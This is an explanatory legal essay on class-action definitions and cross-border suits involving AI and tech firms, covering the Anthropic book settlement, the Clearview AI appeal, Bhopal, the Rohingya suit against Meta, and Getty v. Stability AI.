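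An owner could try to show a larger loss. Alsup noted in his certification order that Anthropic's models performed worse after it stopped training them on pirated books, which suggests the books were worth something to the company. In 2024, the publisher HarperCollins offered authors $2,500 each to license a book for AI training, and an owner could point to that as the price Anthropic avoided paying. But Alsup had ruled that the training itself was fair use, and Anthropic stated in the settlement that none of its commercially released models was trained on files from the two libraries. Even if another judge disagreed about fair use, the owner would still have to show how much of Anthropic's profit came from one book among millions.

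When Alsup certified the class, he wrote that without it "there will likely be no action at all". The owners in that class could claim at least $200 per book, and usually $750 or more, and could ask for their lawyers' fees. Owners who can do neither are even less likely to sue on their own.

The Copyright Claims Board, a small-claims tribunal within the Copyright Office, offers a cheaper route. It can award up to $7,500 for a work whose owner registered too late for statutory damages in court. But the defendant can refuse to take part, and a company facing thousands of these claims would have good reason to. The Board also does not hear class actions.

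A second class action, for unregistered books only, might also be possible, since Alsup accepted that actual losses could be proved for a whole class at once. But it would be expensive to administer. The settlement administrator expects to spend about $15 million handling 482,460 works, or about $31 each, even with registration records to work from. If owners were due $10 per book, finding and paying them would cost more than they received.

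The exclusion left these owners no worse off than if nobody had sued. But they are probably worse off than under a settlement that paid owners like them a reduced amount, as an earlier one over freelance articles in electronic databases did, because even $50 would exceed what most of them could win alone. It is unclear whether Anthropic would have paid more to end these claims too.

The excluded owners may still benefit in one way, because the settlement requires Anthropic to destroy the files it took from the two libraries, subject to any legal duty to preserve them. The Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) describes this requirement as covering all the original files, including those of books not on the list.

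### Foreign books and the ban on formalities

The Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, provides that authors' rights "shall not be subject to any formality" such as registration. The United States joined in 1989. Because the treaty protects foreign works and leaves each country free to set conditions for its own, Congress exempted only foreign works from the rule that owners must register before suing. It kept the registration deadline for claiming statutory damages and lawyers' fees for both foreign and American works.

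An author who cannot claim statutory damages or fees has little practical way to enforce a copyright when the actual loss is $10. This weakens the usual defence of the arrangement, which is that statutory damages are an extra reward for registering and that a foreign author without them still has an enforceable right. American courts have nevertheless applied the deadline as written. In Football Association Premier League v. YouTube (2009), a federal judge in New York held that the owners of foreign works could not claim statutory damages without registering in time, apart from an exception for some live broadcasts.

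The Italian publishers could therefore sue Anthropic now without registering anything, but would probably recover very little. The same rule affects the 2.5 million works in other languages. The amount at stake for those works would be nearly $1.9 billion at $750 each, or $25 million at $10 each.

The class definition did not exclude authors or publishers for being foreign. It covered the British publisher Bloomsbury, and the Mexican novelist Laura Esquivel was a class member until she opted out. A foreign publisher that sold its books in the United States and registered them there had the same rights as an American one. The rule mainly excluded foreign owners whose books Anthropic had copied but who had no reason to deal with the US Copyright Office, including publishers whose books had never had an American edition.

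### Appeals, new suits and Macmillan's promise

The suits that followed the settlement show how much a registered claim is worth. By July 2026, about 100 authors and publishers who had opted out were suing Anthropic, according to Writer Beware. Several of the authors sought up to $150,000 per work. Esquivel and her co-author Jordi Castells joined this group after missing the deadline to opt out. Martínez-Olguín excused them because Castells had never received the notice, and Esquivel had suffered a stroke and could not read the notice, which was in English. They had something to gain from leaving the settlement because their book was registered.

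Three appeals followed the approval of the settlement. Two came from law firms that wanted a share of the fees. The third, filed on August 31, came from a class member who objected to the exclusion of unregistered books, among other things. The court told her to refile it in the correct form, and as of September 2 it was unclear whether the appeal would go ahead. Payments cannot begin until any appeals over the settlement have ended, so an appeal on behalf of the excluded owners could delay payment to everyone else.

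Some authors may recover from their publishers instead. One author quoted by Writer Beware said that one publisher had registered two of the author's books but failed to register three others. The settlement will pay the author only for the first two, although the author had no control over which books were registered. Macmillan has admitted that unregistered books were "largely our mistake" and promised to pay the affected authors what the settlement would have paid them. In April 2026, Writer Beware knew of no other publisher that had done the same. Macmillan still has to work out which of those books Anthropic took, and only one of the two pirate collections is publicly available.

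## Class definitions and who speaks for each group

The owners of unregistered books got nothing from the Anthropic settlement because the class definition did not cover them. People whom a definition covers can also do badly if the representatives who settle for them would gain by giving them less. Federal courts developed a rule against such conflicts of interest in asbestos and copyright cases, and in July 2026 an appeals court used it to undo a settlement with Clearview AI, the face-search company.

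### Writing a class definition

The lawyers who bring a class action propose the class definition, and the judge accepts, changes or rejects it. A good definition rests on facts an outsider could check, such as whether someone bought a product or lived in a state between two dates. "Everyone the hiring tool treated unfairly" would not work, because nobody could say who belonged to the class until the case was over.

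Class members need to be identifiable because people can't file a claim or opt out unless they know they belong to the class. The administrator also has to know whom to pay, and if someone sues later, the defendant has to be able to show that the settlement covered that person.

Federal appeals courts disagree about how easy it must be to identify class members. In Carrera v. Bayer (2013), the Third Circuit overturned the certification of a class of people who had bought a diet supplement, because buyers rarely keep receipts and Bayer had no list of buyers. In Mullins v. Direct Digital (2015), a case about a joint pain supplement, the Seventh Circuit required only a clear definition based on objective facts. It reasoned that a stricter test would block many of the low-value cases for which class actions are most useful.

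The stricter test might well have ended the Clearview case. Clearview copied billions of photographs from public websites and used AI to measure the faces in them, so that a customer with a stranger's picture could find other pictures of the same person. But the company did not know who the people were. In *In re Clearview AI, Inc., Consumer Privacy Litigation* (2025), Judge Sharon Johnson Coleman of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois explained that the settlement's administrator therefore could not write to class members individually and advertised online instead.

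The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Preliminary Order of Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2024) defined the class as everyone who had lived in the United States between July 1, 2017 and June 21, 2024 and whose face had ever been in Clearview's database. Four subclasses applied the same test to residents of Illinois, California, New York and Virginia. The order excluded the defendants and their employees, the class lawyers, and the judges and mediators with their families and staff.

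The public notice, *If Photos or Images of Your Face Have Been Posted* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, 2024), omitted the dates. A man who moved to Chicago in August 2024 could have concluded from it that he was in the Illinois subclass, although the order excluded him.

### The duty to represent every member

In Hansberry v. Lee (1940), the Supreme Court held that a class judgment can fairly bind people who were absent from the case only if someone with the same interests took part. It refused to hold a Black family in Chicago to the result of an earlier class suit, because the owners who brought that suit wanted to enforce an agreement that kept Black people out of the neighbourhood.

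Rule 23 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which governs class actions, makes adequate representation a condition of certification. Since 2018, a judge reviewing a settlement has also had to consider whether it treats class members equitably relative to one another.

Members of a large class never agree about everything, so courts act only when a conflict between them is "fundamental". In Eubank v. Pella (2014), for example, customers who had already replaced their defective windows had different interests from customers who still had them. Courts usually respond by dividing the class into subclasses, each with its own representatives and lawyers.

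### What Clearview agreed to pay

Members of the Clearview class had claims of very different strength. Illinois residents could rely on their state's biometric privacy law, which provides fixed damages. The lawyers for Californians, New Yorkers and Virginians relied on older laws about the use of someone's picture, which no court had yet applied to face recognition in a final judgment. Everyone else mainly had a claim for unjust enrichment, which lets a person recover a gain that someone else unfairly made at their expense.

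| Group | Money available if the claim succeeded | Shares per claimant |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | $1,000 per negligent violation, $5,000 if reckless or intentional | 10 |
| California | $750 or actual loss, plus profits and possibly punitive damages | 5 |
| New York | Actual loss | 5 |
| Virginia | Actual loss and possibly punitive damages | 5 |
| Rest of the country | Clearview's unfair gain | 1 |

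Clearview was a start-up with little cash. Wayne Andersen, the retired judge who mediated the talks, concluded that it could not pay a judgment even in the tens of millions of dollars, and that its secured lenders would be paid first in a bankruptcy. The class therefore accepted a payment equal to 23% of the company's value. An outside valuation in early 2024 put Clearview at $225 million, which made that share worth $51.75 million.

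The class would be paid for its stake in Clearview if the company went public, merged or was sold. A court-appointed settlement master could instead sell the stake or, until September 30, 2027, demand 17% of Clearview's revenue since the settlement's final approval. That revenue would have to reach about $304 million for the 17% to match the stake's estimated value.

In *Plaintiffs' Unopposed Motion and Memorandum in Support of Preliminary Approval*, the class lawyers, Loevy, Kanovitz and Hanson (2024), compared the 23% favourably with the fraction of 1% of its value that Facebook paid in a similar case. But claimants' payments depend on the dollar amount, and Facebook's $650 million fund was more than 12 times as large.

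None of the eight original class representatives agreed to the deal. By then they had left the lead law firm, Loevy & Loevy, with one of its lawyers, who had resigned to start his own practice. The two sides fought over who would run the case. Coleman ruled for the firm in November 2022, according to the case timeline in Law360's *In Re: Clearview AI*. The firm told her that the representatives' lawyers had variously wanted to settle for restrictions on Clearview without money for the class, bankrupt the company, or pursue its customers.

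In May 2024, the firm replaced all eight with four new representatives, one from each of the four named states. Thirty days later, it asked Coleman to approve the settlement.

### One group's gain is another's loss

Suppose 100,000 people from Illinois, 200,000 from the other three states and 1,000,000 from the rest of the country file valid claims. These numbers are invented, and the total number of claims is more than ten times the administrator's highest estimate. Each group holds 1 million shares, so each of the 3 million shares is worth $17.25 before fees. An Illinois claimant receives $172.50, a claimant from one of the other three states $86.25, and each remaining claimant $17.25.

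Changing the ratio moves money between the groups without adding any.

| Shares (Illinois : other three states : rest of country) | Illinois | Other three states | Rest of country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 : 5 : 1 | $172.50 | $86.25 | $17.25 |
| 10 : 5 : 2 | $129.38 | $64.69 | $25.88 |
| 20 : 5 : 1 | $258.75 | $64.69 | $12.94 |
| 1 : 1 : 1 | $39.81 | $39.81 | $39.81 |

Giving people in the rest of the country two shares instead of one adds about $8.6 million to their total. Half of that comes from Illinois claimants and half from claimants in the other three states. Clearview pays the same in every row, so it had no reason to argue about the ratio.

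The lawyers' fees would have taken 39.1% of the fund, leaving about $31.5 million. The administrator expected between 65,000 and 125,000 valid claims, so the average claimant would have received between $250 and $485. An Illinois claimant would have received ten times as much as one from Texas.

Statutory damages give a rough idea of what a fair ratio might be. The lowest fixed sums are $1,000 in Illinois and $750 in California, so two shares for an Illinois claimant to one for a Californian would be right if the Californian's claim were two-thirds as likely to succeed. Unjust enrichment has no fixed sum, so no such calculation is possible. Someone had to choose a number, and choosing one share rather than two or three was worth millions of dollars.

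### The appeal

Two class members from outside the four states, Robert Weissman and Rick Claypool, objected with the help of lawyers from the consumer group Public Citizen. They argued that everyone who had approved the deal belonged to a group that did better than theirs. Coleman overruled them in March 2025, finding no evidence of a conflict and reasoning that the shares reflected the strength of each group's claims.

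On July 13, 2026, three judges of the Seventh Circuit unanimously set aside her approval. Judge David Hamilton (2026), in *In re: Clearview AI*, wrote that no representative or lawyer had been responsible for people who belonged only to the nationwide class. The new representatives were in that class too, but each would collect five or ten shares as a resident of a favoured state. Andersen had described long and difficult bargaining over the 23% but had not explained how anyone arrived at 10, 5 and 1 shares.

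Hamilton thought Coleman might well be right that the Illinois claims were the strongest and the nationwide ones the weakest, and he did not find the shares unfair. But a ranking does not show how large the gaps between shares should be, and he could not judge their size when the people with the smallest payments had taken no part in setting them. He added in a footnote that equal shares would have been unfair to Illinois residents. He also called the replacement of all eight representatives a potential "red flag", a phrase from the Pella case.

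Hamilton accepted most of what the critics disliked about the deal:

- **No limits on Clearview's business.** An earlier settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had already barred Clearview from selling access to most private customers, and unjust enrichment ordinarily leads to a payment, not an order to stop.
- **An uncertain payment.** The stake might turn out to be worth nothing, but a trial could have bankrupted the company.
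- **Victims who profit when Clearview grows.** Weissman and Claypool thought this fundamentally unfair. Hamilton left the wider question of whether such a business should exist to legislators.
- **A broad release.** Members would have given up privacy claims that their lawyers had never brought, which is common in settlements. Hamilton read the release as probably not covering claims under future laws.

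Under the ruling, the parties can therefore still agree to the same stake and even the same shares, provided that someone represents only the nationwide class in the negotiations. The judge did not say whether the four state groups, which shared a law firm, also need separate lawyers.

### The asbestos and freelance cases

Hamilton relied on three earlier rulings. In Amchem v. Windsor (1997), the Supreme Court rejected a class settlement between 20 companies and people exposed to their asbestos. People who were already ill wanted large payments at once, while people who might fall ill decades later needed the companies to set money aside and protect it from inflation. The same representatives had negotiated for both groups. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote that they had served the class as a whole, although each group needed its own representatives.

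Ortiz v. Fibreboard (1999) concerned another asbestos manufacturer, whose main insurance policy had ended in 1959. People exposed to its asbestos before then had more valuable claims because the policy covered them. Defenders of the settlement pointed out that it treated everyone alike. Justice David Souter replied that treating unequal claims equally is itself a decision about how to divide the money, and that the people with insured claims would probably have chosen differently.

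The closest precedent is In re Literary Works in Electronic Databases, which the Second Circuit in New York decided in 2011. Freelance writers had sued publishers for putting their articles in online databases without permission. The settlement put articles registered in time for statutory damages in Category A, those registered too late in Category B, and unregistered ones in Category C. If the claims exceeded the $18 million cap, the administrator would cut Category C payments before any others, possibly to zero.

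All of the representatives owned registered articles, and some also owned unregistered ones. Suppose a writer has one article in each category. Moving $50 from Category C to Category A leaves her total unchanged, so she has no reason to resist, but a writer with only unregistered articles loses the $50. The judges agreed that unregistered articles were worth less but said they could not know how much less unless someone had bargained for Category C alone.

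The Clearview representatives had even less reason to protect the least favoured group. A freelance writer with articles in every category received some money through Category C, but an Illinois representative received nothing as a member of the nationwide class, and each dollar paid to that class reduced his own share.

### Does every group need its own lawyer?

The case for separate representatives runs as follows.

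1. A class settlement ends the claims of people who did not negotiate it, which is fair only if someone with the same interests negotiated for them.
2. When the fund is fixed, groups with claims of different value have opposing interests in how to divide it.
3. Representatives from a favoured group gain from a smaller payment to everyone else, and representatives with every kind of claim may not care how the money is divided.
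4. A judge who sees only the finished deal cannot tell what an unrepresented group would have won, because the lawyers on both sides want approval.
5. Each group with a fundamental conflict therefore needs its own representatives and lawyers before the parties agree on the division.

Critics can reasonably say that judges can weigh claims themselves, since they do so whenever they ask whether a settlement is large enough. In a 2022 case that Hamilton quoted, the First Circuit allowed a judge to set the division where the relative value of the claims is "clear-cut". That rule might have been enough if Coleman had only needed to rank the Clearview claims, but she also had to approve a ratio of ten to one.

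Members can also protect themselves by objecting or opting out. Coleman was reassured that only 16 people had objected and 1,008 had opted out. But someone who expects $17, or has never heard of the case, is unlikely to write to a judge. The low numbers therefore reflect the small stakes more than members' views on whether the division was fair.

Cost is a stronger objection. Extra lawyers do not enlarge the fund, so their fees are a loss to the class as a whole. In the example above, a $500,000 lawyer for the nationwide class would cost its million claimants 50 cents each and might win them several dollars each. Hiring a lawyer for each of ten groups would cost $5 million, nearly a tenth of the fund, and every added lawyer could delay the deal to get a larger share.

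Delay can hurt claimants just as much, particularly when the defendant might run out of money. The freelance writers first settled in 2005 but did not receive their cheques until 2018. The subclass ruling accounts for only part of that delay, because the case had already spent years in the appeals courts and the Supreme Court over whether judges could approve a settlement that included unregistered works.

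The hardest objection to giving each group separate counsel is that there is no natural place to stop dividing the class. The nationwide claims arose under the laws of 46 states and territories, which differ on unjust enrichment. A hiring tool that scores applicants for hundreds of employers could produce groups by state, employer, age, race and software version. Souter conceded in Ortiz that "at some point there must be an end to reclassification with separate counsel".

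Hamilton required separate representation only for groups whose interests conflicted over how to divide the fund. He wrote that people in the nationwide class did not need a representative for each state because they all wanted a larger share for that class. This reasoning holds as long as everyone in the class receives the same amount. If the lawyers for the nationwide class proposed paying Texans twice as much as Ohioans, they would create the same conflict within the class.

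A workable compromise is to appoint separate lawyers only for negotiations over dividing the money, and only where the law offers groups clearly different remedies or where some people are hurt now and others may be later. That would have added one lawyer in the Clearview case. In *Seventh Circuit Undoes Novel Privacy Class Settlement*, Maatman, Ryan and Zmick, who advise companies, read the decision as a warning to resolve such questions early, since an otherwise reasonable deal can collapse on appeal.

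### Left out, or included at a discount

The Anthropic and Clearview settlements treated weak claims in opposite ways. The Anthropic settlement left owners of unregistered books out of the class, so they kept their right to sue. The Clearview settlement included a nationwide class, but its members would have received a tenth of the Illinois payment and lost their right to sue.

For someone who files a claim, a small payment is usually better than being excluded from the class. Few people would sue Clearview alone for unjust enrichment, so $17 is probably more than they would get otherwise. For someone who does nothing, exclusion is slightly better because, according to the notice, class members who did not respond would receive no payment and still be bound by the result.

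If 1% of the nationwide class claimed $17.25 each, the average gain would be about 17 cents per member, which would leave members better off on average only if the claims they gave up were worth less than that. In practice, the claim rate would have been far lower. Even if the class had just 100 million members, 125,000 claims would be one for every 800 people. Coleman used the expected number of claims as the size of the class when she checked that it was large enough, although she wrote elsewhere that the class covered most of the country.

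Class members can also challenge a settlement, so the law gives more protection to people included on bad terms than to people who are excluded. Weissman and Claypool could appeal because they were class members, while the unregistered authors had no standing to object to the Anthropic settlement.

Requiring separate representation for groups with conflicting interests may encourage lawyers to define weaker claimants out of a class, because including them means finding them a representative and risking an appeal. Judge Alsup's registration rule in the Anthropic case excluded owners of unregistered works. This avoided a conflict between owners who could claim statutory damages and owners who could not, the same conflict that had led the Second Circuit to call for separate representation in Literary Works. Separate representation would have cost more, but it would have given the unregistered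 owners a chance of being paid.

### Back in the trial court

The case is back before Coleman. Hamilton did not require the parties to reach a similar deal, or any deal. If they settle, Coleman will have to consider why all eight original representatives were replaced. If the new terms include a similar cash option, she will also need to look at Clearview's finances herself, because she approved the first settlement without estimating what that option was worth.

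Public Citizen's page on the case, *In re Clearview AI Consumer Privacy Litigation*, lists nothing after the July ruling, and no new settlement appears to have been announced by early December 2026. Nearly seven years after the first lawsuit, class members have received no money.

A separate suit, Renderos v. Clearview AI, has also continued in a California state court. The plaintiffs accuse the company of violating the state's constitution and its privacy and consumer protection laws. Biometric Update's *No end in sight for Clearview's US biometric data privacy lawsuits* reported a trial date of March 1, 2027, which would make Renderos the first case against Clearview to reach a jury.

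## Place: which court, whose law, which residents

Where people lived affected the size of their payments in the Clearview settlement. When harm crosses a national border, place can decide whether a person has a usable claim at all. That depends on three questions that news reports often treat as one: which court can hear the case, whose law applies, and which residents are eligible.

| Question | What the judge considers | If the claimant loses |
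|---|---|---|
| May this court hear the case? (jurisdiction) | Whether the defendant or the events have enough connection with the place | The claimant has to sue somewhere else |
| Should this court hear it? (forum non conveniens, Latin for "inconvenient forum") | Whether another court could hear the case, and where the witnesses and records are | The court sends the claimant elsewhere, although it had the power to decide |
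| Whose law applies? (choice of law) | Whether the countries' rules differ, and which country has the better reason to want its own applied | The case stays, but the claimant may lose under the chosen rule |

In the United States, a company can be sued in its home state wherever the harm occurred, so a California court can hear a suit against Meta about events in Asia. The court might still decline the case because an Asian court is better placed to decide it, or keep the case and apply the law of an Asian country.

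### Bhopal

In December 1984, toxic gas escaped from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killing thousands of people and injuring hundreds of thousands. The American company Union Carbide owned just over half of the Indian firm that ran the plant. India's parliament made the government the victims' sole representative, and the government sued Union Carbide in New York.

The Indian government took the unusual position that its own courts were too slow, and too inexperienced in mass injury cases, to handle the Bhopal suits. Judge John Keenan disagreed and dismissed the suits in 1986 on the ground of forum non conveniens. Most of the witnesses and records were in India, and he thought that keeping the case would be a kind of imperialism. The US Supreme Court had held in Piper Aircraft v. Reyno (1981), which arose from a plane crash in Scotland, that a judge may dismiss foreign claimants' suits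 even if the law in their home country favours them less. That disadvantage should count heavily against dismissal only if the remedy there is so poor that it amounts to none.

Keenan made Union Carbide accept the authority of the Indian courts and give up any defence based on time limits. He also required it to pay whatever judgment those courts reached, provided they met basic standards of fairness, but an appeals court struck out this condition. In 1989, India's Supreme Court approved a settlement of $470 million, though the government had demanded more than $3 billion. Indian authorities eventually made awards to more than 570,000 people, which works out at about $800 each before interest.

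The victims might not have done better in New York. In March 1986, American lawyers for some of them had tentatively accepted $350 million, which India opposed as too little. But a New York jury could have awarded far more, and after the dismissal the Indian negotiators could no longer use that possibility as leverage.

Few claimants get a trial after a dismissal of this kind. The law professor David Robertson surveyed lawyers in 1987 about cases that American courts had sent abroad. Of the 85 cases in the replies, fewer than 4% had reached trial in a foreign court. Most American lawsuits also end without a trial, so the figure is weaker evidence of the effect of dismissal than it first seems.

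### The Rohingya suit against Meta

The Rohingya are a mostly Muslim people from western Myanmar. Military operations there in 2016 and 2017 drove hundreds of thousands of them into Bangladesh. In 2021, a refugee living in the United States sued Meta, Facebook's owner, under the name Jane Doe. The *Class Action Complaint* (2022) sought more than $150 billion on behalf of a class. A second anonymous plaintiff joined later.

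The plaintiffs allege that Meta arranged for phones sold in Myanmar to come with Facebook preinstalled, but offered no Burmese-language way to report dangerous posts and employed too few moderators who could read Burmese. They say the algorithm Facebook introduced in 2009 ranked posts by how much reaction they drew. A false story about a Rohingya plot would draw more angry comments than a recipe, so more people would see it and react. Its author, seeing the likes and shares, would then write more like it. The plaintiffs do not allege that Meta favoured anti-Rohingya posts as such.

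No court has tested these allegations, because the case ended before either side had to produce evidence. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed it in January 2024 under California's two-year limitation period for personal injury. The plaintiffs were injured in 2012 and 2017. California starts that period later for people who could not reasonably have discovered their claim, but Rogers held that the plaintiffs should have discovered theirs by 2018, according to MediaPost's *Judge Throws Out Lawsuit Against Meta Over Rohingya Genocide*. Meta's alleged role was public by then, and a report commissioned by Facebook came out that year. On her reasoning, the time to sue ran out in 2020.

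The plaintiffs said they learned of Facebook's role only in 2021. One could not read or write English when she fled. Courthouse News' *Meta faces appeal of $150 billion hate speech lawsuit* reports that the appeal judges divided over this delay in December 2024. Meta's lawyer argued that anyone who knows she has been wronged must investigate. Judge William Fletcher asked whether a woman in a refugee camp really had "an obligation to consult an American lawyer". Judge Marsha Berzon worried that the plaintiffs' rule had "no stopping point", and Judge Ryan Nelson worried that Californian courts could be hearing such claims in 50 years.

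In *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (2026), decided on April 28, the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal without answering the question, holding that Section 230 protected Meta as the publisher of other people's posts. Nelson wrote that under the circuit's earlier rulings, matching users with posts is part of publishing, even if the users never asked for them. The algorithm also treated anti-Rohingya posts like any others, so Meta had not helped to make them unlawful. The plaintiffs' best chance may have been their complaint about the missing Burmese reporting tool, since a 2025 ruling had let a similar claim proceed against Twitter, but they lost that claim by barely mentioning it in their appeal.

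Section 230 immunity would have barred these claims no matter who brought them or how early, so it is not an eligibility rule. But before Nelson could apply it, he had to address the plaintiffs' argument that Myanmar's law, which has no such immunity, should govern instead. That step depended on where the plaintiffs came from.

### Myanmar's law as a condition

California's test for choosing between two countries' laws has three steps.

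1. The judge checks whether the two countries' rules differ.
2. If they do, the judge asks whether each country has a real interest in applying its own rule to this case.
3. If both have one, the judge applies the law of the country whose interests would suffer more from losing.

The plaintiffs failed at the second step. The American interest was clear because Congress wrote in Section 230 that it wanted to promote the growth of the internet. To show Myanmar's interest, the plaintiffs' expert relied on the general law of civil wrongs and two statutes, but he conceded that he could find no Myanmar case about a social media company. One statute dealt with electronic signatures and data storage. The other punished threats, bullying and defamation over a telecommunications network but did not address the liability of platforms as publishers. Nelson concluded that Myanmar's interest in protecting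 people from harmful posts was real but "insufficiently incorporated into the positive law of the country", meaning its statutes and court decisions.

This works like a condition of eligibility. If the same algorithm had boosted the same kind of post in a country whose parliament had made platforms liable for incitement they promote, a woman injured there would probably have passed the second step. The judges would then have had to weigh her country's interest against America's, and she might still have lost. But the difference between her case and Jane Doe's would be her country's legislation, not what Meta did or how badly she was hurt.

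The rule can be defended. Californian courts take conflicts with foreign law seriously and will not assume one from a hypothetical interest, and the plaintiffs had the burden of showing what Myanmar's law was. Goldman, in *Ninth Circuit Panel Goes Out of Its Way to Question Section 230*, found it intuitive that an American immunity protects an American company sued in America, though he added that he is no expert on choice of law. But courts in countries with judge-made law routinely apply general principles to new kinds of defendant, so the absence of a Myanmar decision about Facebook may show only that nobody had sued.

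The test also works badly when a state attacks its own residents. In California, the Rohingya lost an argument partly because the government persecuting them had not passed laws that would have helped them. On November 19, 2026, the International Court of Justice held by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya. Solomon (2026), in *The ICJ Has Ruled on Myanmar's Genocide. What About Facebook?*, reports that the judges examined 43 Facebook pages run by or linked to the military and counted the hate campaign as evidence of genocidal intent. But they rejected, by fourteen votes to one, the claim that the posts were direct incitement to genocide. The court hears disputes between states, so it had no power to rule on Meta.

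### The two concurrences

All three judges agreed on the result but disliked the precedents behind it. Berzon, joined by Fletcher, wrote that "publisher" should cover only traditional publishing work, such as deciding whether to print, alter or withdraw something. In her view, a recommendation is the platform's own message. She relied on Moody v. NetChoice (2024), in which the Supreme Court described a platform's arrangement of posts as its own expression, and on Anderson v. TikTok (2024), in which the Third Circuit refused Section 230 protection to TikTok's recommendations. She urged the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider its position.

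Nelson, concurring with his own opinion, also thought that the circuit had stretched Section 230 too far, but he preferred to correct this in a case about a modern algorithm. He described the 2009 algorithm as primitive and not tailored to individual users. Berzon answered that the complaint did allege personalised recommendations, and that the difference should not matter anyway. Nelson also doubted that Facebook is a "product", so he expected the claims to fail under ordinary California law.

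The majority assumed, without deciding, that a state's choice-of-law rules could displace Section 230. Nelson would have held that they cannot, because the Constitution makes federal law supreme and foreign law would enter the case only through California's own rules. On that view, the content of Myanmar's statutes would be irrelevant, and a claimant from a country with detailed platform laws would lose just as Jane Doe did. Internet Cases' *Ninth Circuit shuts down Section 230 argument* notes that future plaintiffs can try the argument again because the majority did not decide the question.

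In May 2026, the plaintiffs asked for a rehearing before 11 judges, as MediaPost's *Court Urged To Reconsider Meta Liability Over Recommendations* reported. Meta opposed the request in June, according to Law360's *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*, and no decision appears to have followed by early December. Goldman points out that even if the plaintiffs won, they would still have to defeat the limitation ruling, which nobody has overturned.

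### Ethiopian claims in a Kenyan court

A similar case has gone further in Nairobi. In October 2021, during Ethiopia's civil war, a viral Facebook post identified the chemistry professor Meareg Amare as Tigrayan and linked him to the rebels. Three weeks later, gunmen followed him home from his university and killed him. His son Abrham, the former Amnesty International researcher Fisseha Tekle and Kenya's Katiba Institute petitioned the High Court of Kenya in December 2022. They want a $2.4 billion fund for victims of violence incited on Facebook, according to allAfrica's *Amnesty Welcomes Kenya Court Ruling Allowing $2.4b Lawsuit Against Meta*.

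In April 2025, a judge of the High Court of Kenya ruled that he could hear the petition in *Meareg & 2 others v Meta Platforms, INC* (2025). The petitioners' link to Kenya was that moderators in Nairobi reviewed posts from Ethiopia. In February 2023, another Kenyan judge had already kept Meta in a suit by Daniel Motaung, a moderator employed by one of its contractors. According to the website Conflict of Laws, that judge was persuaded partly by the argument that Meta offers its services and earns advertising revenue in Kenya.

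The 2025 ruling settles only jurisdiction. According to Amnesty International's *Meta can be sued in Kenya for role in Ethiopia conflict* (2025), the petition raises constitutional questions serious enough to need a larger bench, which the Chief Justice has to appoint, and Meta asked for permission to appeal. The case was due back in the High Court on November 12, 2026, nearly four years after the petition was filed. *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026) argues that Kenya's government has in effect sided with the company because it wants outsourcing jobs.

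If the petitioners win, they may have to collect in the United States. Since 2010, a federal law has barred American courts from enforcing a foreign defamation judgment against a platform that Section 230 would have protected. Meta would probably ask courts to treat a judgment about incitement the same way. A claimant can therefore find a court willing to hear the case and still face Section 230, the rule that defeated the Rohingya plaintiffs.

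### Getty Images and the place of training

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued the London company Stability AI in England in 2023, alleging that it had trained its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on millions of Getty's pictures without permission. The English court had power over a London company, but British copyright law covers only copying in Britain, and Stability said the training had happened elsewhere. In December 2023, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith let the claim go forward because evidence of British training might still emerge. No such evidence emerged, and Getty dropped the claim during the trial in June 2025.

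Getty also argued that offering the finished model to British users amounted to importing an infringing copy. In November 2025, Smith accepted that a downloadable model could count as an imported article, but held that this model was not an infringing copy because it does not store the pictures it was trained on. Getty won only a narrow trademark claim over watermarks that appeared in some generated images. In December, Smith gave Getty permission to appeal on the import question.

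Getty could afford to sue Stability in the United States as well, first in Delaware and then, after a dispute over jurisdiction, in California, but few photographers could do the same. Smith had already refused to let one company sue in England on behalf of more than 50,000 photographers who license their work through Getty. The proposed group consisted of people whose copyright Stability had infringed, so, as with "everyone the hiring tool treated unfairly", membership depended on the outcome of the case.

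### A model that crosses two borders

Suppose a Californian company trains a model that scores loan applicants. Its Irish subsidiary runs the model on servers in Dublin and sells the scores to banks in a southern African country with no statute on automated lending. The model scores people who share a phone as bad risks, so the banks wrongly turn down 50,000 of them, who lose about $200 each. The total loss is $10 million, but no single applicant could afford to sue.

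| Court | Will it hear the case? | Whose law? | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | It has power over the parent company but might send the case abroad | California's three-step test, under which a country with no relevant law may count for little | American rules against credit discrimination generally do not cover lending abroad |
| Ireland | Yes for the subsidiary; EU rules ordinarily forbid a judge to decline in favour of a non-EU court | Ordinarily the law of the country where the damage occurred | Ireland largely forbids outside investors to fund lawsuits |
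| The applicants' country | Probably, because the harm happened there | Its own | The companies may have no assets there |

The Irish court is the most likely to keep the case, but it would apply the law of the applicants' African country. If that country follows the English tradition, its judges may be reluctant to award compensation for purely financial loss caused by carelessness, such as the loss from a refused loan. The Irish court would then hear the case without a rule that supports the applicants' claim. They might persuade a judge at home to develop the law, but they could then need an Irish or Californian court to enforce the judgment.

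The company can move its servers or train its next model elsewhere, as Getty's case suggests, but the applicants cannot change where the bank refused them. A rule based on where the harm occurred is therefore harder to evade than one based on where the training took place. It also burdens a small developer more, because the developer may not know every country in which people use its freely available model.

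### Sovereignty, predictability and collecting the money

The usual defence of territorial limits begins with sovereignty. If Californian judges decided how Indian factories or African banks must behave, they would impose American policy on people who never voted for it. This argument is strong when a country has made a choice, such as granting platforms immunity to attract investment, but weak when it has never considered the matter. In the Bhopal case, the argument went against the wishes of India, which wanted the New York court to act.

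Companies also need to know which rules apply to them. A company subject to the law of every country its software reached would struggle to comply or to buy insurance. But the need for predictability doesn't justify keeping foreign claimants out of a company's home courts, because a company can expect to be sued where it is headquartered and already follows the rules there.

Enforcement is often another reason to sue in the defendant's home country, because its assets are there. After American courts sent Ecuadorian villagers' pollution claims against Texaco back to Ecuador, the villagers won a judgment there against Chevron, which had bought Texaco. The award was eventually set at about $9.5 billion. Chevron had almost no assets in Ecuador, and in 2014 a New York judge barred the villagers' lawyer from collecting in the United States after finding that he had obtained the judgment by fraud.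 The case shows why defendants want some check on foreign judgments, and how much claimants can lose when the defendant's assets are outside the country that decides the case.

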